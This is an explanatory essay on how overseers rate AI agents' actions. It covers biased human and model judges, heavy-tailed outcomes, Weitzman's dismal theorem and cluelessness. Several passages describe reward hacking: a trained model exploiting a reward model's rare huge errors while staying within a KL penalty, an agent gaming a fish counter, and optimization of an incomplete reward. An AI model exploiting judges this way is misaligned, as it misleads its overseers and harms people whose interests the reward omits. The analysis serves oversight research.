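| Measure | AI ideas' lead before execution | AI ideas' lead after execution | Differential bias towards AI ideas |
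| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | +0.87 | −0.17 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | +1.25 | −0.59 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | +1.17 | −0.66 | 1.83 |
| Overall | +0.79 | −0.56 | 1.35 |

The last column is the difference between the first two, taking the later scores as the true values. This difference is statistically significant on all four measures, but the AI ideas' small deficits after execution are not significant when each idea counts once. So there is good evidence that the first reviewers favoured AI ideas too much, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better. If the two kinds were equally good, the reviewers' initial preference was entirely bias.

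Each later score reflects one researcher's attempt, so it includes luck as well as the value of the idea. Averaging over the 19 and 24 projects in the two groups removes some of this luck. The people who carried out the AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on them on average, which could have lowered the results. However, reviewers rated the two groups' code equally and found the projects about equally faithful to the original plans. The winner's curse is an unlikely explanation because the ideas were assigned at random, not chosen for their high scores.

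A more likely cause is that the first reviewers often judged an idea as if it would work. One wrote that a proposal would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Suppose two projects would each score 7 if their method works and 3 if it doesn't. If the first has a 30 percent chance of success, its expected score is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2. If the second has an 80 percent chance, its expected score is 6.2. A reviewer who assumes success, instead of averaging over success and failure, gives both projects a 7 and misses the 2-point difference between them.

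The first reviewers also overlooked practical weaknesses that the second group noticed, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs. Six of the AI ideas proposed having people evaluate a model's answers, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One of these ideas had called for native speakers to rate the answers, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusions.

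Within each group, early scores also predicted later scores poorly. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, and the correlation for excitement about AI ideas was −0.32. With so few ideas, all of these correlations are compatible with no relation, and some with a modest positive one. Luck in the experiments would also weaken the correlations, even if the reviewers had judged expected values well.

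### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler task. Judges read descriptions of two methods with the same goal and predicted which had done better on most of the tests in a published paper. This avoids vague scales, but counting correct answers isn't enough to separate bias from noise.

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics. The majority vote of the five was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 64 percent. Taking the best person on each topic gave 60 percent, but they picked these people by their scores on the same pairs, so the winner's curse inflates that figure.

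The experts' errors look more like shared bias than independent noise. Each expert agreed with the majority of their group 75.1 percent of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority only about 69 percent of the time, and over 45 pairs a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The experts therefore shared some opinions, but these did not help them find the right answers. They seem to have shared the belief that complicated mathematics is a good sign. Wen and colleagues picked out pairs in which the more mathematical method was the worse one, and the experts often chose it. Asking more experts with the same preference would not correct this bias.

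Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs whose outcomes were known and let it search older papers. It got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right (64.4 percent), seven more than the experts did. That lead is suggestive but not secure. The full test set of 1,585 pairs provides stronger evidence that training helped, as the model's accuracy rose from about 52 to 77 percent. The scoring was strict, because the model saw each pair in both orders and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong.

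This result suggests combining the two kinds of feedback by training a judge on the results of past actions, then having it rate new actions without seeing their results. The trained model also got 63.6 percent right on unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues, so it had probably learned something that applies beyond published papers. But an agent trained to get high ratings from such a judge might find ideas that the judge overrates, as the chatbots did with their customers. The model's accuracy can't rule this out, because the ideas it was tested on weren't written to get high ratings from it.

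Wen and colleagues checked whether the model was using shortcuts. Whether an idea was new or came from a famous laboratory had no noticeable effect on its judgments, but it slightly favoured longer descriptions. How the model gets its information can also create a bias. An earlier version that read only the abstracts of older papers favoured old ideas and was right 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for a version that read summaries of the full papers.

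*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models trained on past results can match or beat leading general-purpose models at predicting which research ideas will succeed. It proposes using these smaller models to reward AI agents that do research, but has not yet tested them in a system that generates ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that models acting as reviewers pay too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with expert reviewers. An overseer who relied on such a model would tend to underrate original but unpolished work.

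### Did unpredictability cause the bias?

Unpredictability had almost nothing to do with the shoppers' bias, since the chatbot could have told them the truth. Its role in the reviewers' bias is less clear. The reviewers assumed the methods would work, which was a mistake only because nobody knew whether they would. But a reviewer could have avoided this mistake by estimating the chance of failure and averaging over both results.

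None of these experiments varied how unpredictable the outcomes were while keeping everything else the same, so none directly tests the claim that unpredictability need not bias an overseer. A direct test could ask the same people to compare two actions in a calm system and in a chaotic one. For example, they could judge the effect of enlarging each of the two kinds of fish pond. If their differential bias were about the same in both systems, that would support the claim. The experimenter would need to observe many outcomes of each action in the chaotic system to know the true averages.

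Large randomized trials are another way to test judgments for bias. Averaging over thousands of people removes much of the luck from a treatment's measured effect, so the difference between an expert's forecast and that effect is mostly the expert's own error. Comparing forecasts with effects for several treatments would also show whether the expert overrates some kinds more than others.

The biases measured so far are specific to the judges and choices studied. Customers who could check a product list would have been harder to mislead, and reviewers might now be less generous towards AI ideas than they were towards Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. An overseer therefore can't use a figure such as the research study's 1.35 points in the break-even rule for a different decision.

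## What happens when rare outcomes dominate the average?

Rare, extreme outcomes can contribute so much to an action's expected value that both results and judgment become poor ways to estimate it. A series of trials will usually miss these outcomes, and a judge has to guess the odds of events that hardly anyone has seen. Judgment is more accurate when the judge knows what causes the rare event and can work out its probability from more common ones. It is less accurate if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors, because an agent that looks for high ratings will find those errors.

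### The Pareto distribution

The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a heavy tail. When the minimum is 1, the chance that an outcome exceeds x is 1/xᵅ, where α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. The mean is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise, and the variance is infinite if α is 2 or less.

| Tail exponent | Median | Mean | Chance of exceeding 1,000 |
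| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1 in a billion |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | 21 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 | 2.0 | infinite | 1 in 1,000 |

The typical outcome is almost the same in the last four rows, but the mean ranges from 6 to infinity. An overseer who thinks the exponent is 1.2 when it is 1.1 will value the action at 6 instead of 11. The same error does little harm when the tail is thinner, since mistaking an exponent of 3 for 3.1 lowers the estimated mean only from 1.50 to 1.48.

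Realized outcomes are also a poor guide to expected value. At an exponent of 1.1, half of the mean comes from outcomes above 1,024, which occur about once in 2,000 trials. A series of 100 trials has a 95 percent chance of including none of them, and without them it averages about 5.5. An overseer who relied on that average would usually prefer a certain outcome of 8 to an action with an expected value of 11.

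When rare outcomes dominate the average, adding trials reduces its error very slowly. At a tail exponent of 1.1, halving the typical error takes about 2,000 times as many trials, instead of the usual four times. The break-even rule for choosing between ratings and outcomes can't be used here.

An overseer who knows that the outcomes follow a Pareto distribution can learn faster by estimating the exponent from all the results, including ordinary ones. With 100 results, the standard error of the usual estimate is about 0.11. Exponents within one standard error of 1.1 imply means ranging from below 6 to infinity, so the estimate is still useless for most decisions. With 12,000 results, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the mean is probably between 10 and 12. But the method assumes that unseen outcomes follow the same curve as observed ones. If something such as the size of a market limited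 outcomes to 1,024, the mean would be 6, and an overseer could not detect the limit from a hundred smaller results.

### Rare losses with a known cause

Suppose a factory saves £60 each time it skips a weekly check on a pressure tank. If it skips the check, the tank will burst in a week when the relief valve and the alarm both fail, which would cost £1 million. Each fails in one week out of 100. If they fail independently, the chance of a burst is 1 in 10,000 each week, so bursts cost £100 a week on average. Skipping the check therefore has an average net loss of £40 a week.

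An agent that learns from results would probably learn to skip the check. There is a 97 percent chance that 300 trials include no burst, in which case every trial gives a reward of £60. By the formula for n used earlier, the agent would need about 170,000 skipped checks to learn reliably that the saving isn't worth the risk.

An engineer can reach the right answer without seeing a burst, because failures of a single valve or alarm are common enough to count. Records covering 3,000 weeks would show about 30 failures of each part, enough to estimate the chance of a burst to within about 25%. The engineer's approval would be close to −£40, and an agent trained on it would keep doing the checks.

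The engineer's estimate of £100 a week assumes that the two parts fail independently. If a power cut disables both of them once in 1,000 weeks, the expected cost is nearly £1,100 a week, even if each part still fails one week in 100 overall. Because each part's failure rate would be the same in both cases, someone would have to compare the dates of the failures to find the error.

### The dismal theorem

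In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the tail of a probability distribution can make an expected loss unbounded. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

Weitzman's model compares consumption today, set at 1, with consumption C about two centuries from now, after any damage from climate change. People value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less, in proportion to 1/C^η, where η measures their aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much. The amount of consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in the future is proportional to the average of 1/C^η over all possible outcomes.

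If the logarithm of C is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, this average is finite. But people have to infer the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. Averaging over its possible values turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has a much heavier tail. At a large distance x from the centre, its density falls only in proportion to 1/x^(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k is the strength of prior knowledge.

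Suppose n + k = 10 and the logarithm of consumption drops from −20 to −21. The probability density falls by about 39 percent, but an extra unit of consumption becomes 7.4 times as valuable. Each further step therefore adds more to the average than the one before, and the average is infinite. If the standard deviation were known to be 1, the density would fall by a factor of about 800 million over the same step, and the average would be finite. With more observations, the contributions start growing at a lower level of consumption, but they still grow without limit, because any finite set of data contains few catastrophes or none.

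If the average is infinite, an overseer has nothing to estimate, so it makes no sense to ask how biased the estimate is. Weitzman made the average finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, but he did not think this solved the problem. He based the minimum on how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. If they value a life at 100 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, which he thought might suit the end of civilization better, it is about 0.1 percent. An extra unit of consumption at the minimum is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today in the first case and a million times as much in the second. The average is finite in both cases, but it can depend heavily on the level of the minimum, which nobody knows.

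The fish pond can produce the same difficulty, even though its stock always stays between 0 and 100. Suppose an angler needs one hour to catch a fish in a full pond, and the time is inversely proportional to the stock. In the calm pond, a fish always takes two hours. In the chaotic pond, the median is also two hours, but the pond is sometimes almost empty, and the waiting time has a tail with an exponent of 1/2. The average wait is therefore infinite. If anglers give up after 100 hours, the average is about 13 hours. If they give up after 10,000 hours, it is about 127. The heavy tail appears because the owner cares about the waiting time, which grows without limit as the pond empties. Chaos alone doesn't cause it, since the average stock is still 50 fish.

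Weitzman allowed an exception for cases where strong prior knowledge limits the total damage, as when an uncertainty affects only a small part of someone's wealth. Most of the decisions an overseer rates are probably like this. The refund email could lose the company a valuable contract, but the loss could not exceed everything the company and its partners have. Weitzman thought the exception did not apply to climate change. Drawing on 22 published studies and allowing for gases released by warming soils, he assumed a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and argued that the uncertainty was a reason to take them more seriously.

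### Replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem's conditions are too limited to apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed the argument in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), with a simplified version in which a heavy tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. The result also depends on how fast the damage grows compared with how fast its probability shrinks. With η = 2.5 and one Pareto tail, each halving of consumption multiplies the loss of utility by about 2.8 and divides its probability by 5.7. Each halving therefore adds half as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total is finite. With η = 3.5 and a heavier tail, each halving multiplies the loss by 5.7 but divides its probability by only 4, so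 the total has no limit.

Nordhaus also separates problems in which the tail matters greatly from problems in which it prevents any answer. His example is a rule on how far to build from an earthquake fault. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year and set the distance at 100 metres. They can then include earthquakes with a chance of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the distance settles, the tail may be important, but the planners can still choose a rule. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best rule. An overseer could run the same check on any rating by adding rarer and rarer outcomes to see whether the ranking of the actions changes.

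The ranking can be stable even when the values are infinite. The enlarged pond holds 10 percent more fish at any given share of capacity, so the angler's wait is always about 9 percent shorter. Both ponds have an infinite average wait, but the larger pond is clearly better. Nordhaus makes the related point that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts would not affect the choice of policy, however much they added to the expected loss.

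Nordhaus's strongest objection is to the value that Weitzman's formula gives to near-zero consumption. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under the formula, society should pay however small the chance is, even if it is 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nordhaus suggests treating such an outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

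In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), Millner reviews the criticisms and finds this one the most robust. He is less convinced by some economists' objection that an infinite price for the first unit of future consumption doesn't mean society should give up everything. They argued that if people could set aside a guaranteed reserve, future consumption would never fall below it and further units would have a finite value. Millner accepts this reasoning but doubts that any climate policy can guarantee a reserve. If spending only makes a catastrophe less likely, the expected loss may be infinite at every level of spending. In one version with standard assumptions, where damage grows with the square of the temperature, the loss is finite only if η is below 1.5. With a steeper damage curve that Weitzman proposed later, the limit is 1.15. Both limits are below 2, which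 Weitzman had taken as a plausible value of η.

Millner shows that a more general type of utility function keeps the expected loss finite, but he does not think this settles how bad a catastrophe is. Even if everyone puts a finite value on it, their combined loss can be unbounded. For example, suppose half the population rates a catastrophe as a loss of 2, a quarter as 4, an eighth as 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average, however small the group is, so the average grows without limit as more groups are included. An overseer that averages many people's ratings could have the same problem.

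The evidence on climate is mixed. Nordhaus argued that records of ancient climates put a high but secure upper limit on how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide can cause, and that past collapses in consumption were not common and severe enough for the theorem to apply. The economic records are weaker evidence, because no economy has experienced 10°C of warming. They may leave out the most extreme outcomes, like the 100 trials that miss everything above 1,024. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2021) examined estimates of the damage caused by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Results from two of three widely used models did not support the theorem. Results from the third supported it for most ways of estimating the tail, but only when the model gave the distant future nearly as much weight as the present. A collection of previously published estimates gave the theorem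 qualified support.

In a reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his theorem than to their particular form. The objections do not refute the simple idea that, where losses have no clear limit, an overseer's valuation can depend mostly on assumptions about events that nobody has observed.

### When the judge's errors have a heavy tail

A judge's errors can have a heavy tail even if every real outcome is modest. The highest-rated action tends to be overrated even when they don't, but when they do, a very high rating may be almost no evidence that the action is good.

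Suppose the true values of actions are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the judge's errors have the same distribution, an action rated 10 has an expected true value of 5, and one rated 100 has an expected true value of 50. If the errors instead have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 2, those expected values fall to about 0.3 and 0.03. True values as high as 5 are so rare that a large error is a much more likely explanation for either rating. The action rated 100 has the lower expected value because its rating is even more certain to come from a large error.

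In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general results of this kind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They split an action's rating into its true value V and an error X, and consider an agent that picks at random among actions rated above some threshold. If V and X are independent, X has a heavy tail, and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the chosen actions falls back toward the average for all actions as the threshold rises, so stricter selection eventually gains almost nothing. If the tail of X is thin enough and V has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without limit.

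Their main subject is a common safeguard in training chatbots. A developer trains a language model to earn high ratings from a reward model, a program that predicts people's ratings, and subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of P ln(P/Q) over all possible answers, where P is an answer's probability under the new model and Q its probability under the original one. Developers hope that the reward model is fairly accurate for answers like the original model's.

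Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can't be relied on when errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the errors follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, so that one in a million of the original model's answers is overrated by more than 1,000 points. A new model that gives such answers once in 100 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 20 points with a divergence of only 0.08. A model that instead gives an answer overrated by more than a million points once in 100,000 times also gains about 20 points, with a divergence of only 0.00015. In both cases almost all the answers are the same as before, so their true quality has hardly changed. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, producing an error above 1,000 once in 100 answers would require a divergence of about 5,000, which the penalty would easily prevent.

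This result holds even if the error depends on the true value, but it shows only that such models exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, which could still improve the answers. They worry more about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target, because a model can then raise its reward by making rare errors larger while its answers get worse.

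They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model and 16,000 chatbot-written strings with the larger one. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the larger model's rewards for random text were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high rewards found nothing dangerous. Answering with the highest-reward string 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by a few hundredths of a point, with a divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about those two models but weak evidence about human overseers or newer reward models. The search also covered only a minute fraction of possible strings.

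A thin tail may not be enough either if the size of the errors depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the judge is right on average about actions of every quality. The judge makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on actions whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and rates all other actions perfectly. Almost all the very high ratings then go to the middling actions, however high the threshold is set. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which training harder on a reward model eventually made true performance worse.

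### Capping, trimming and setting limits

The simplest remedy is to cap the reward. With an exponent of 1.1 and a cap of 1,024, the Pareto outcomes have a finite variance, and averaging them works normally. But they average 6 instead of 11, so an agent would wrongly prefer the sure payment of 8. Capping losses has the opposite effect and makes a risky action look better than it is. If the overseer counts every loss above £100,000 as £100,000, the risk of a burst tank appears to cost £10 a week on average instead of £100, and skipping the check looks worthwhile. Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

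Caps are safer when they guard against a judge's errors. If true values almost never exceed 5, a rating of 100 is almost certainly a mistake, and treating it as 5 loses little information. But the overseer must cap each rating separately. If only the average rating is capped, the model can reach the cap with a few outputs that the judge vastly overrates, and can then improve its score only by staying closer to the original model. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the best models by this measure would be hardly better than the original.

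A bounded value function, such as the one Nordhaus recommends, expresses a judgement that outcomes beyond the bound are no worse than outcomes at it. If that judgement is right, the bound adds no bias. A company with £200,000 can lose no more than that if the tank bursts, so its expected cost is £20 a week. Skipping the check is then profitable for the company, but its neighbours and creditors bear the other £80 of expected weekly cost. Whether the bound introduces bias depends on whose losses the overseer is supposed to count.

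Statisticians also have estimators of the mean that are less sensitive to extreme results. One is the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. It works well for symmetric distributions, where the values discarded at each end balance. For the Pareto outcomes with an exponent of 1.1, discarding the top 1 percent lowers the average from 11 to about 3.8. Another method divides the results into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. Suppose one of the 300 skipped checks did lead to a burst. The ordinary average would be a loss of about £3,300 a week, which is far too pessimistic. With 15 groups of 20 weeks, the burst would affect only one group, so the median would still be a gain of £60 and would not reflect the only evidence of danger.

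Importance sampling avoids this by simulating the rare event more often than it really happens and giving each occurrence less weight. Engineers could simulate the tank with a burst in one week out of ten and count each burst as a loss of £1,000 instead of £1 million. The average cost is still £100, but 300 simulated weeks now estimate it with a standard error of about £17 instead of about £580. The method adds no bias if the engineers know the true probability of a burst, but if their figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated cost will be too.

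The same idea helps when the stakes vary widely between decisions. If they follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, 90 percent of decisions are worth between 1 and 10, and only 0.09 percent are worth between 1,000 and 10,000, yet the two groups have the same total value. Ordinary training would give an agent very little practice with the second group. A developer could show it those decisions a thousand times as often and divide their rewards by a thousand, which leaves their total weight unchanged. This works only for decisions that someone can recognize beforehand as important.

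An overseer can also set a separate limit on the worst cases, for instance by rejecting any action with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing £1 million, and compare the remaining actions by their capped averages. Judging whether an action passes is easier than judging its expected value. For example, lowering a Pareto exponent from 1.05 to 1 raises the mean from 21 to infinity, but raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 only from 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 1,000. However, the overseer no longer ranks actions purely by expected value. An action slightly over the limit fails whatever its benefits, and one slightly under it passes even if it could lose far more than £1 million. The limit can also fail when an agent acts many times. A thousand independent actions that each just satisfy it have a combined chance of about 1 percent of at least one such loss, so the overseer has to limit the total risk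 too.

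## What if the consequence that matters was never considered?

A limit on the chance of a large loss protects only against losses that someone has thought of. An estimate that leaves out some consequences can still rank two actions correctly if the omitted consequences differ in value by less than the included ones do. This is often a reasonable assumption when a person picks an action for ordinary reasons. It is much riskier when an agent has searched through many actions for a high reward, because the search may favour an action because of an effect that the overseer overlooked.

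### How much can an estimate leave out?

The expected value of an action a has two parts:

μ(a) = m(a) + u(a)

Here m(a) is the modelled part, the expected value of the consequences the overseer considers, and u(a) is the omitted part, the expected value of all the others. The gap between two actions is Δ = Δm + Δu. An overseer who estimates the modelled parts perfectly still estimates the gap as Δm, so their differential bias is −Δu. They rank the actions wrongly when Δu has the opposite sign from Δm and is larger in size.

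Digging out the pond raised its average stock from 50 to 55 fish. Suppose the digging also cracks the clay layer that holds the water in, a possibility the owner hasn't thought of. If the leak removes 4 fish on average, digging still raises the average to 51. If it removes 10, the average falls to 45 and the owner should have left the pond alone.

The refund email has a modelled value of £80. If the supplier's contract is worth £10,000 to the company, the email is worth sending as long as it raises the chance of losing the contract by less than 0.8 percentage points. An overseer who remembers the contract can at least ask whether the email is likely to raise the risk by that much.

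### Do unforeseen effects cancel out?

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are almost entirely clueless about what our actions will lead to. This was part of an objection to consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make an act right or wrong. *Cluelessness*, a page by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes a reply that many people find attractive at first, which is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they average out to zero and we can probably ignore them. Lenman had already rejected this kind of reasoning as part of his objection.

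*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) defends the reply for expected effects but not for actual ones. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a slight delay will almost certainly change which child it is. Everything that child does, and its consequences, then depend partly on the decision to help. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared remote effects to the furthest ripples on a pond, which soon fade to nothing. Greaves answers that the number of people affected grows from one generation to the next.

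The actual effects are also unlikely to cancel. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. If helping the old lady is worth 1, and the choice has 10,000 independent later effects each worth +1 or −1, their total is about 80 away from zero on average. In 49.6 percent of cases, the total is negative and outweighs the benefit of helping.

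The expected value of helping is still 1, because each later effect averages zero. These effects behave exactly like luck, adding 10,000 to the variance and nothing to the bias. By the formula for n, an overseer who judged by results would need to compare about 27,000 pairs of cases to learn reliably that helping is better, while one who ignored the later effects would get the answer immediately.

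This reasoning depends on treating the two signs as equally likely, and Lenman objected to that step. The step relies on a principle of indifference, under which we give equal probability to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle contradicts itself when applied without restriction. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, we could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and conclude that the chance of red is one half. We could also list ten colours and conclude that it is one tenth.

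Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some restricted version must be right, even if nobody can yet state it exactly. We rightly give a coin an even chance of heads when we know nothing else about it, and statisticians often start from a similar assumption when they analyse medical trials. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. *The Cluelessness Objection*, on Utilitarianism.net, adds that we have no good reason to expect that saving a life now is more likely to cause a distant genocide than to prevent one.

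This seems right, but it applies to fewer cases than an overseer might hope. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if we have clear reason to think one action makes it more likely than another does, even if it is unlikely either way. The lost contract is foreseeable in this sense, because a demand for money is more likely to annoy a supplier than to please one. An overseer who forgot about the contract has left out evidence that anyone who considered the matter would have had, rather than found that the evidence was balanced.

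### Conflicting reasons

Greaves calls the cases above "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, we have some reasons to think one action's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The standard calculation counts the deaths averted among children under five. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and through later births, and those effects may be larger in total than the benefit to the children. People disagree about whether a larger population is good or bad. Greaves also raises Emily Clough's worry that health services paid for by outsiders may weaken people's demands on their own governments.

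Indifference doesn't apply here, because the arguments on each side differ in kind. Suppose a net has a direct benefit of 1, and its knock-on effects are worth either +3, with probability p, or −3. The expected value is 1 + 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 2, which is positive only if p is above one third. If the evidence supports any p between 0.2 and 0.8, the expected value could be anything from −0.8 to 2.8.

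Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should hold a whole set of probabilities instead of one. She allows that a sceptic may be right that we should just settle on one probability and act on it. An overseer who trains an agent with numerical rewards has to do something like that. An overseer who settles on p = 0.5 will give the net a value of +1, and a colleague who settles on 0.3 will give it −0.2. These rewards would push the agent in opposite directions, and neither would show how arbitrary the choice of p was.

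The boundary between simple and complex cases is disputed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (Yim, 2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Greaves writes that complex cases are everywhere, not only in charity. Even the email has conflicting side effects, since some suppliers may respect a customer who checks invoices closely. But the company can count how many suppliers renewed their contracts after such requests. Nobody has a comparable record of how population changes turn out over centuries. The difficulty is therefore much greater for an overseer who wants to count every consequence of an action than for one responsible for a company's accounts.

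An overseer may also never have thought of an effect. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues that this unawareness is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act for the good of everyone, now and in the future. The indifference argument relies on comparing a story in which an action causes some effect with the opposite story, which someone who has never thought of the effect can't do.

One possible reply is to treat all unconsidered consequences as a single possibility and estimate its value from experience. If previous work on pond beds has led to unexpected losses of 3 fish on average, and leaving ponds alone has led to unexpected losses of 1, the owner should subtract 2 fish from the estimated benefit of digging. That lowers the benefit from 5 fish to 3, so digging is still worthwhile. The owner can make this correction without listing the possible surprises, but needs records of past surprises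 from similar enough actions, so the method can't answer DiGiovanni's worry about the distant future.

### When the model itself is slightly wrong

The cracked clay was missing from a list of effects, and a model's equations can similarly leave out a term. This is a structural error, meaning an error in the model's form rather than its starting data. The philosophers Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014) argued that even a small structural error in a nonlinear model can make its probabilities badly misleading. If so, an overseer who relies on a distribution of outcomes instead of forecasting a single one may be no better off.

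The pond can show how this happens. Suppose that when the owner's rule predicts a share L of capacity for next year, the true share is

L − 0.02L(1 − L)

With a capacity of 100, the owner's rule is never wrong by more than half a fish over one year. Suppose also that the owner has counted carefully and knows the stock is between 19.95 and 20.05 fish (the rule allows fractions). The owner's rule then predicts a stock between 7 and 17 fish in year 7, so the owner would put the chance of finding fewer than 20 at 100 percent. Under the true rule the stock will be between 29 and 45, so the chance is zero. A more careful count would make the owner more confident in the wrong range without correcting it.

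This error barely changes the long-run average stock, which is about 49.75 fish under the true rule instead of 50. Enlarging the pond still raises the average by 10 percent, because the correction, like the original rule, depends only on the share of capacity in use. An owner deciding whether to enlarge the pond to raise the average stock in year 20 would therefore choose correctly, but one deciding whether to sell fishing permits for year 7 would not.

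Some other errors make predicted long-run frequencies wrong. At a growth factor of 3.83, the stock settles into a three-year cycle that never takes it below about 16 fish, but an owner who believes the factor is 4 will expect fewer than 10 fish in one year out of five. That owner might pay to insure against a nearly empty pond, which would never happen once the cycle was established.

Critics have questioned how widely such examples apply. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) distinguish a modest reading of the argument, that some models are unreliable for some purposes, from a sweeping one that would discredit much of climate modelling. They find gaps in the case for the sweeping reading. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019) ask how common the effect is. They dispute the claim that small changes in a model's structure have been mathematically shown to ruin predictions as generally as small changes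 in a chaotic system's starting state do.

The critics' caution seems justified, because the same error that ruined the forecast for year 7 left the long-run average almost unchanged. But their replies don't show that any particular model is safe. An overseer has to know which feature of the distribution the decision depends on, and whether plausible errors in the model would change that feature.

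### Why search breaks the symmetry

Training can link the choice of an action to its unforeseen effects, and the cancellation argument assumes there is no such link. Suppose an agent looks after the pond and earns reward for the number of fish a counter records near the inlet. It tries 1,000 feeding routines, none of which changes the stock. Some draw fish towards the inlet and others drive them away, so on average a routine picked at random doesn't change the count. If the effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 fish, the routine with the highest count will appear to add about 32 fish.

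The overseer overlooked the difference between fish in the pond and fish near the inlet. Counting again wouldn't reveal this mistake; it would confirm the result, because the routine really does bring fish to the counter. In the optimizer's curse, by contrast, a fresh rating of the winning action would expose most of the error.

So far the agent has only wasted some feed, but greater harm can follow when the reward leaves out something that competes with what it includes. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) studies a simplified model in which the reward covers only part of what people value. It proves, roughly, that a perfect optimizer of the incomplete reward can score arbitrarily badly on the complete one if arbitrarily bad states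 are possible.

For example, an agent might divide 100 litres of water a minute between the pond and a garden. The owner values each at the natural logarithm of the water it gets, so every halving does the same harm, but the reward counts only the pond. An even split would be worth 3.9 + 3.9 = 7.8. Giving the pond 99 litres is worth 4.6 in total, and giving it 99.99 litres is worth almost 0. The last 0.99 litres raise the pond's value by 0.01 and lower the garden's by 4.6. The agent still sends them to the pond, and with finer control of the water it could increase the loss without limit.

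*Consequences of Misaligned AI* studies remedies that include limiting the agent's impact and letting people correct the reward while the agent moves slowly enough for the corrections to work. An owner who saw the garden wilting at 90 litres could add the garden to the reward before much was lost.

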